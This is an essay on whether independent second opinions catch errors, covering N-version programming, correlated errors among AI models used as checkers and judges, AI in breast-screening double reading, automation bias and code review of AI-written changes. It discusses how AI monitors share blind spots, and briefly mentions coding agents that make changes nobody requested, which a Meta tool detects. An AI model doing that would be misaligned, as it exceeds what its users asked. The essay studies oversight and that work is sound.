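In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and choosing each output by a vote among the programs. This method, called N-version programming, could improve reliability enormously if the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss the work with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared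 its output with a reference program's.

Of the students' 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

Collusion between classmates is an unlikely explanation, because in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Four students wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a line, forgot one of the two ways that can happen. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and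 lead different people to the same mistakes.

Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the one problem they tested. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

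Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agent software, the model and the programming language varied, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification given to every agent.

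Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that took the majority answer failed 131 times. Most of this improvement came from outvoting an occasional bad program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. But a group can't outvote a fault that two of its members share, and about a third of the groups still failed on some tests.

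### Can a second AI redo the investigation?

A second AI could reinvestigate every question without seeing the first one's verdict, at far less cost than a person. Its agreement would be weaker evidence the more errors it shares with the first.

Asking the same model again provides little independence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, answered each question 50 times. On difficult science questions, the main version's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, that answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

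Different models also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Matches were more common between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

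That figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. The correlation ρ measures whether they go wrong on the same questions, and it can also be high. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) pick the better of two responses in 400 test pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation of their errors was 0.56. With those figures, the formula implies that agreement between two of them raises confidence from 92% to about 95%. If their errors were independent, agreement would raise it above 99%.

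Adding models doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The average correlation between the judges was 0.39. By a standard formula, *k* judges with average correlation ρ carry as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these nine were equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

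Hard questions seem to explain only part of the panel's shortfall. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, and found that it accounted for at most about a third of the shortfall. Shared training could plausibly explain the rest, but a question that people find easy may still be hard for every model.

Choosing a model from another family also helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues took 15 models that anyone can download and compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. With one method of reading the models' internal judgements, changing family cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The gain is so small because a lower ρ shrinks only the second term of the formula and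 leaves *p*₁*p*₂ unchanged.

In programming, using different models helps more than rewording the instructions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24% when all five came from one model. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

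Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, about twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict, though with only 17 cases the estimate has a wide margin of uncertainty. A company using any of these models as its second checker would have missed the errors on those 17 problems.

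People's errors can be much less alike than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

It is unclear whether better models will be more independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Kim and Garg's team found the same. In the programming experiment, however, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models.

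An AI that reviews another's answers can also favor models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

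A company that doesn't know the right answers can't calculate the correlation directly, but Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to detect some shared errors. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that pattern looks the same as two correct answers. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, but the method could establish only a minimum of 2% to 11%.

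### When an independent checker makes things worse

Independence is of little use if the checker is often wrong. Suppose the AI that is right 90% of the time gets one of three second checkers. Over 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong, the results would be:

| Second checker | Wrong verdicts caught | False alarms | Chance that the answer is right when the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, independent | 90 | 90 | 98.8% |
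| 90% accurate, correlation 0.5 | 45 | 45 | 94.0% |
| 60% accurate, independent | 60 | 360 | 93.1% |

The weak but independent checker catches 15 more errors than the accurate but correlated one, but it raises eight times as many false alarms. Somebody would have to settle 420 disagreements to find 60 errors. If the company took the weak checker's answer whenever it disagreed with the original verdict, accuracy would fall from 90% to 60%. To improve accuracy, a checker has to fix more errors than it creates, and whether it does depends partly on what happens after a disagreement.

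Hossain and colleagues' results show the same trade-off. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five smaller models, but the smaller models were right just 66% of the time. A panel of six leading models and the five smaller ones reached 91.5% by majority vote, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. The gap in ability was narrower on a second dataset, where those three models were right 71% of the time and the smaller ones 65%. There the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three alone.

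A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 answered only 84.3% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it. Acting whenever either of two checkers raises a flag prevents a weaker checker from outvoting a better one, but it also produces more false alarms. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes an earlier project that used several models to select papers for a literature review and kept any paper that at least one model selected. The project found more of the relevant papers but also kept more irrelevant ones.

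Competence matters for human second opinions too. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared ways of getting further opinions on 240 skin lesions. Misclassification was lowest when every reviewer was a specialist in skin pathology and highest when all were general pathologists. For the earliest melanomas, no strategy did much to reduce variation in diagnosis.

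## What has double reading in radiology shown?

Breast screening programmes have collected second opinions on millions of women, and their records show how much difference an independent check makes. In most European programmes, two readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts). Each reader decides whether the images look normal or the woman should be called back.

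Programmes handle disagreements between readers differently. Many use arbitration, in which a third reader or a small group reviews the images and makes the final decision. English centres arbitrate every disagreement, and some also arbitrate cases in which both readers want to call the woman back. In Germany, if either reader finds something suspicious, both readers hold a consensus conference with a senior radiologist. Other programmes have no arbitration and call a woman back if either reader wants to.

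Both readers work from the same images, so only the order and visibility of their opinions vary. Further tests, including biopsies, show who was right about the women who come back. For the rest, researchers wait for interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. They then calculate three figures:

- Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found.
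- Specificity is the share of women without cancer who did not get a call-back.
- Predictive value is the share of called-back women who had cancer.

An interval cancer isn't always a reader's mistake, because the tumour may have been invisible or absent at screening. The ecancer news report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that readers could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier images.

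### What a second reader adds

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in the south of the Netherlands. The second reader could not see the first reader's decision, and there was no arbitration. First readers called back 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers called back another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. With only one reader, the programme would have missed 12% of the cancers that the two readers found.

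For each extra cancer found, the additional call-backs included 6.5 women without cancer, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first readers found. The invasive cancers that only the second reader caught were also more often of the lowest grade (59% against 40%), and some of these might never have harmed the woman. First readers knew that a colleague would check the same images, so they might have read differently if they had been the only reader.

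These figures also give a rough idea of how much the two readers' misses overlapped. Counting interval cancers, the first readers missed 250 of 866 known cancers, and the second readers caught 82 of those, or 33%. If the second readers had been equally good and their misses independent, they would have caught about 71%. But many of the interval cancers were invisible to any reader. If a quarter of the interval cancers were visible, the second readers caught about 64% of the visible cancers that the first readers had missed, compared with 83% under independence. About half of the apparent overlap would then come from the invisible cancers.

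### Hiding the first reader's decision

In the English records that Cooper and colleagues analysed, second readers were about five percentage points more likely to agree with a first reader's call-back if they could see it. This matters because most centres arbitrate only disagreements. If first readers call back 1,000 women at their first screening, then by the study's estimates 302 cases go to arbitration when the first decision is hidden and 253 when it is visible. In the other 49 cases, the second reader agrees with a call-back she would have questioned if it had been hidden, and at most centres nobody looks at the images again before the woman gets her letter.

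If second readers copy call-backs, arbiters have fewer chances to cancel unnecessary ones. The results for all 1,119,191 women fit this explanation:

| | First decision hidden | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| Called back after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Predictive value of a call-back | 22.1% | 20.6% |
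| Sensitivity, with three years of follow-up | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Specificity, with three years of follow-up | 96.9% | 96.7% |

There was no clear difference in the number of cancers found, but there was a difference in unnecessary call-backs. If hiding the first decision caused all of that difference, it would have spared about 1,600 of the women in the right-hand column a call-back for a cancer they didn't have.

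Copying probably didn't cause the whole gap. Of the 43 centres, 37 used almost entirely one setting, and they may have differed in other ways, such as how experienced their readers were. First readers, who had no colleague's decision to copy, also called back fewer women where the second reader could not see their decision (5.09% against 5.35%). They may have behaved differently because they knew a colleague would see their decision, or the centres may have differed. Cooper and colleagues found a similar gap in call-backs at the six centres that used both settings, so differences between centres are less likely to explain all of it.

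An earlier Dutch comparison found a different benefit from hiding the first reader's decision. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), as summarised by Cooper and colleagues, reported a sensitivity of 83% when the decision was hidden and 76% when it was visible. Hiding it also reduced interval cancers from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 screenings. The programme had no arbitration, so every doubt a second reader raised led to a call-back. Hiding the first decision therefore increased both the number of cancers detected and the share of women called back unnecessarily, which rose from 2.2% to 2.6%.

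The Dutch team later asked a third reader to settle the disagreements retrospectively. Estimated sensitivity was 76% with the decision hidden and 72.7% with it visible, and predictive value was 31.2% and 27.5%, respectively. The researchers did not test these differences directly. Still, the benefit of independent readers appears to depend on how a programme handles their disagreements. They find more cancers but cause more unnecessary call-backs if there is no arbitration, whereas the main benefit with arbitration is fewer unnecessary call-backs.

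Second readers may also defer more to some colleagues than to others. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 screenings by 11 readers in north-east Scotland. The software initially hid the first reader's opinion, but the second reader could choose to see it. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves, and less often with less experienced ones. For four of the ten readers the researchers could test, agreement with the same partners changed significantly depending on who read first.

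The software kept no record of who had looked, so the researchers inferred the influence from the pattern of agreement. They found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers it found, but with only 712 cancers spread over 81 pairs, and no data on interval cancers, they could easily have missed a link. Pairs that agreed less sent more cases to arbitration. A pair with moderate agreement beyond chance (0.4, where 1 is perfect) sent 36 more cases per 1,000 than a pair with high agreement (0.8).

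### Where programmes have put the AI

An AI can take part in double reading in several ways, and four recent studies differ in who saw its output and when.

- MASAI is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe its design and early results.
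- PRAIM is a German study of 461,818 women, in which radiologists chose for each case whether to use the AI. Its results are in Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.
- GEMINI tested an AI on 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, combined live use with simulations.
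- Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replayed past cases from two London centres, so their results did not affect anyone's care.

| Study | Who saw the AI's output, and when | Human reading dropped |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI (Hernström and colleagues) | Readers saw a risk score from 1 to 10 before they read the images. They switched on marks around suspicious areas at the end of their reading. | The second reading for scores of 1 to 9, about 92% of women |
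| PRAIM (Eisemann and colleagues) | Readers using the AI software saw a "normal" tag before reading. An alert about a suspicious area appeared only after a reader had judged the images clear. | None |
| GEMINI (de Vries and colleagues) | Nobody saw it during routine reading and arbitration. Arbiters then saw it in cases where the AI wanted a call-back and the routine process had decided against one. | None in practice; the researchers simulated dropping some |
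| London cases (Warren and colleagues) | First readers had made their decisions years earlier without AI. Arbiters saw the AI's marks and the first reader's decision. | The second reading, in every case the AI could process |

Employees of the companies that made the AI were among the authors of the reports on PRAIM, GEMINI and the London cases.

### MASAI: readers who know the AI's score

MASAI used the AI's score to decide how many people should read each case and also showed readers the score, so their readings were not blind to the AI's assessment. Hernström and colleagues intended showing the score to create a "beneficial bias", making readers slower to suspect cancer when the score was low and more alert when it was high.

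Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results. Together with the earlier figures, they show:

| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
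| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in unnecessary call-backs. The trial was mainly meant to test whether interval cancers would become more common, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its safety standard but did not establish a reduction, although ecancer presents the 12% as an effect of the AI.

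The rise in sensitivity is statistically clear, but most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Finding a cancer early may save a life, but screening can also find cancers that would never have caused trouble. The evidence is mixed on whether the extra cancers were of this kind. The lowest grade of the most common pre-invasive cancer did not increase, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade.

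The radiologists in the trial often overruled the AI. They had instructions to call back any woman in the AI's highest risk group, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was obviously false, but they called back only 39% of these women.

Nobody can tell from MASAI how much of the benefit came from showing readers the score, because no group of radiologists used the same AI but read the images before seeing its output. The score could have helped them find cancers, the marks could have prevented oversights, and the second reading of high-risk cases could have caught cancers that were still missed. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also raises the possibility that sorting cases by risk makes radiologists unknowingly change how readily they suspect cancer.

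### PRAIM: an alert after the reader has decided

The German software influenced readers at two points. Before reading, they could see which cases the AI had tagged as normal, which was more than half of them. The AI classified about 1.5% of cases as suspicious with high confidence, but it showed an alert only after a reader had judged the images clear. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the reader could change her assessment or dismiss the alert.

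Readers saw such an alert in 2,233 cases and changed their assessment in 1,077, which led to 541 call-backs and 204 detected cancers. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That may be slightly too strong, because each case had two readers and the other might already have suspected cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 dismissed alerts were correct.

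After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and slightly fewer women were called back with the AI. The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists used the AI software for the cases tagged as normal and then switched to other software for the rest, which left the comparison group with more of the suspicious cases. The researchers had to change their analysis plan when they learned of this. They checked their new method in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem.

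### Keeping the AI's opinion separate

In GEMINI, the AI's results stayed hidden until two readers and, where necessary, an arbiter had finished. The AI then flagged 1,345 cases in which they had decided not to call the woman back. Arbiters reviewed these cases again with the AI's marks visible, usually for less than half a minute each. They called back 55 women and found 11 cancers. Four of those 11 cases had already gone to arbitration in the routine process, so at least one reader may have correctly recommended calling the woman back and been overruled.

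de Vries and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need a call-back. Combined with the extra check, this would have increased cancer detection by 10.4% and cut human readings by up to 31%. The simulation assumes that first readers would work in the same way if they knew that no colleague would follow them. The researchers do not yet have data on interval cancers, so they can't say whether any of the 1,290 women whom the arbiters left alone had a cancer that the AI had spotted.

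Warren and colleagues could answer that question because their cases had more than three years of follow-up. They compared two versions of the process, one in which the second reader was the human who had originally read the images and one in which it was an AI made by Google. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases from both versions.

The AI noticed many cancers early. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the interval cancers and 34% of the cancers that came to light at the next screening, three years later. Two human readers had flagged 15% and 13%. But the arbiters rejected most of these early warnings:

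| Share of cancers flagged | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 100% | 93% | 99% | 92% |
| Interval cancers | 15% | 6% | 32% | 9% |
| Found at the next screening | 13% | 6% | 34% | 8% |

The arbiters overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or later developed it. But they also correctly overruled it for 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it flagged for recall, and wrongly accepted its verdict for the other 817. They had to pick out a few hundred cancers from thousands of normal cases, and they had reason to distrust the AI. It often marked several areas at once, and it didn't use a woman's earlier mammograms, which can show that a suspicious spot has looked the same for years.

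In some of the 93 cases, the AI was also right for the wrong reason. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of them. The AI had marked somewhere else in 36 of those 84, and had marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24. An arbiter who overrules the AI because the tissue it marked is healthy has judged that evidence correctly, even though the woman has cancer elsewhere in the image.

Replacing the second reader with the AI made little difference to the results. Counting every cancer found over the following three years, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it. Readings fell by half and arbitrations rose by 53%, but the researchers estimate that the change would still save about 40% of reading time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation with the same AI but different women, in which replacing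 the second reader raised cancer detection by 17.7%. Warren and colleagues, who used real arbiters, found no clear increase.

These results complicate the case for independence, because a disagreement helps only if somebody settles it correctly. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists also read without seeing the AI's result, and cases with a high AI score went to a consensus discussion (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI increased cancer detection by only 4%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the increase was larger in MASAI partly because radiologists had the AI's information while reading. They also mention the difference in AI software as a possible reason, and no trial has yet distinguished between the two explanations.

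### What happens when the AI is wrong

A screening trial includes few cases in which the AI misleads a reader, and researchers may never identify them. To study such cases, they have to create them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct grade this often:

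| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The two columns cover different mammograms, with no unaided readings for comparison, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of overreliance.

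*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports that comparison for brain scans. Nine readers checked 20 scans for bulges in the blood vessels, with and without an AI. On scans where the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as normal without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. These results look better for experts than the mammography result, but nine readers are too few to show that experience protects readers from being misled by the AI.

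An AI can also change a doctor's treatment plan without changing how the doctor reads the images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast-imaging simulation with trainee radiologists, the AI sometimes gave wrong estimates of cancer risk. When the trainees had graded a case correctly, they still changed the treatment plan to match the AI's error 19.4% of the time, so a study that recorded only the grades would have missed much of the AI's influence. The trainees gave a wrong grade but chose the right plan in 4.3% of assessments.

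One possible remedy is to make the reader commit to an answer first. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in animal X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others recorded a provisional answer before seeing them. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first did not make the task take longer.

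Committing to an answer therefore protected the radiologists from bad advice but also led them to disregard some good advice. None of the large screening studies has compared the two orders directly. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees reassessed mammograms with an AI's output and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed the grade, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed out something they had missed and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. This is worrying because the reader becomes surer of her answer without finding anything new in the image.

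Distrust can be harmful too. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), warns of "algorithmic aversion", the tendency to reject an AI's advice, as well as automation bias. The London arbiters may have shown some of this aversion when they overruled correct warnings, although the AI's misplaced marks also gave them good reasons to do so.

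### How screening can improve while readers are misled

AI-supported screening found more cancers in the MASAI and PRAIM studies, but readers in experiments did badly when the AI was wrong. These findings are compatible because the overall result depends on both how often the AI errs and how much harm each error does.

Suppose 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI recognises it in 900 of them. The totals below are close to the sensitivities in MASAI, but the split between the rows is invented:

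| | Women with cancer | Found without the AI | Found with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recognises the cancer | 900 | 700 | 785 |
| AI calls the images normal | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 805 |

When the AI is wrong, readers find only half as many cancers as they would have found alone, but screening still finds 65 more cancers overall than it would without the AI. If the AI missed 300 of the 1,000 cancers and affected readers the same way, the net gain would be only about six. If it missed more than roughly 32%, screening would find fewer cancers with the AI than without it. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, so its results show how readers respond to errors, not how a screening programme with a good AI would perform.

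The PRAIM data suggest the same trade-off in real screening. The AI assessed every woman's images, even when her radiologists did not use it, so we can compare how often radiologists with and without it found cancers in cases that it had tagged as normal. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 such cases (13 per 100,000) when at least one of them was using the AI software, and 25 among 107,164 (23 per 100,000) when neither was.

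Automation bias could produce this pattern, but so could chance, since the numbers are tiny, or the way radiologists chose which cases to read with the AI. If the tag had made radiologists complacent, those using the AI should have called back a smaller share of the women tagged as normal, but they did not. Even if the tag caused the entire difference, it would have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers in the AI group, while the alerts led them to find 204.

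The benefit and the harm fall on different women. A woman whose cancer the AI tags as normal may be worse off than she would have been with two unaided readers, even if the average detection rate rises. Her risk is higher if the programme has dropped the second reading, as MASAI did for most women, because no colleague will check the images if the AI's tag leads the first reader to pass them.

An AI's errors may also be more common among some women than others. Warren and colleagues report that Siemens machines produced only 0.9% of the images used to train the London AI, although they make up 16% of the machines in England's screening programme. On Siemens images, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI than with two human readers, but across all machines it was slightly higher. The Siemens images included only 35 cancers, so the difference may be due to chance. But a centre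 that uses Siemens machines could not rule out a real loss by looking at the average for all women.

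## What does code review catch without running the code?

In breast screening, both readers work from the same images. Code reviewers can choose how much of the evidence to look at and can produce new evidence by running the program.

Developers usually propose a change to a program in a pull request, which contains a description of the change and a diff, a list of the lines it removes and adds. Other developers comment on the pull request and decide whether to merge it into the program. Many projects also have a test suite, a set of small programs that run parts of the code on chosen inputs and check the results against the expected ones. If an AI wrote the change, the description is its report and the code is the underlying evidence.

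### Six depths of checking

Suppose the company with the 400 invoices has a program that flags any two payments with the same invoice number. Suppliers write the same number as "INV-212" or "INV 212", so the company asks an AI to make the program ignore spaces and hyphens. A reviewer can check the resulting pull request in six ways, each of which could expose a different fault:

| Check | A fault it could expose |
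|---|---|
| Read the description | The AI mentions only spaces. |
| Read the diff | The description mentions spaces and hyphens, but the new line of code removes only spaces. |
| Read the surrounding code | The refunds page still searches for invoice numbers in their old form and no longer finds them. |
| Run the given tests | A test of the monthly report, which used to pass, now fails. |
| Write new tests | A payment with no invoice number crashes the program. |
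| Reimplement the change | On last year's payments, the reviewer's version and the AI's disagree about a supplier that restarts its numbering every January. |

The checks lower in the table draw on more evidence, but they don't always take more work. A computer can run the given tests in minutes, while reading the surrounding code may take hours. A very careful reader might predict the crash without running anything, but she would have to think of a payment with no invoice number and trace it through the code. Reimplementing the change is a full reinvestigation and takes about as much work as writing the original. It can expose faults she never thought of, unless she repeats them in her own version.

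Only some bugs are visible in the diff. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers pull requests that had introduced known bugs, 1,000 from open-source projects and 800 from one large company's private code. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of the open-source cases. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards.

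AI reviewers did much worse on the private code, partly because far more of its bugs were impossible to infer from the diff. They could open the rest of the code and run it, but they mostly read and searched. Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns. Some reviewers also failed because they believed a misleading description or comment. The benchmark counts only known bugs, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the reviewers raised.

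*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool Meta built to check the description against the diff. One AI works out what the developer wanted, mainly from the developer's conversation with the coding agent. Another summarises the diff without seeing the author's description, and a third compares the two. In Meta's own evaluation on 118 changes, the tool's ratings of the mismatch agreed closely with those of human annotators (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The method can reveal that an agent solved the wrong problem or made changes nobody requested, but it can't show that code matching the request works.

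### Starting from someone else's comments

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a reviewer begins with an AI's review. They planted 48 faults, ranging from wrong calculations to duplicated code and misleading documentation, in 12 short programs. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, with 24 reviews in each of three conditions. Developers started with nothing, a review by GPT-4, or a complete list of the planted faults, which the researchers had written but presented as an AI's work. Everyone could read the whole program and run it, so the conditions differed only in what the developers saw first.

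| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, kept from the supplied review | none supplied | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Share of planted faults reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

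Developers given GPT-4's reviews kept 89% of its points and looked mainly at the places it had commented on. Their reviews were longer, but the additional points were mostly minor, and they reported no more of the planted faults than developers working alone, who found half. GPT-4's reviews already included 42% of the faults on average, so the developers added few. If they had also found half of the faults GPT-4 missed, the total would have been about 71%. Some faults may have been hard for both GPT-4 and the developers, but the developers also commented on fewer different lines, which suggests that the AI's review narrowed their search.

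Even the complete list saved no time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The time differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that AI reviews slow people down either. The experiment was also too small to rule out a substantial effect on fault-finding. GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds that a developer reported a given fault, according to the researchers' statistical model.

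Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has finished her own, but developers may prefer to see it first. The 2025 study *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* tried two designs at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that showed an AI review at the start and one that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the first, though it depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

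An earlier reviewer's comment can also help developers find other bugs of the same type. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers each review one of two code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of the same type, and about half the developers saw a comment from an earlier reviewer pointing out one of those two. In one change, the comment concerned a missing value that would crash the program, a kind of bug reviewers seldom look for. Of the 21 developers who saw that comment, 13 found the other bug of that type, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it.

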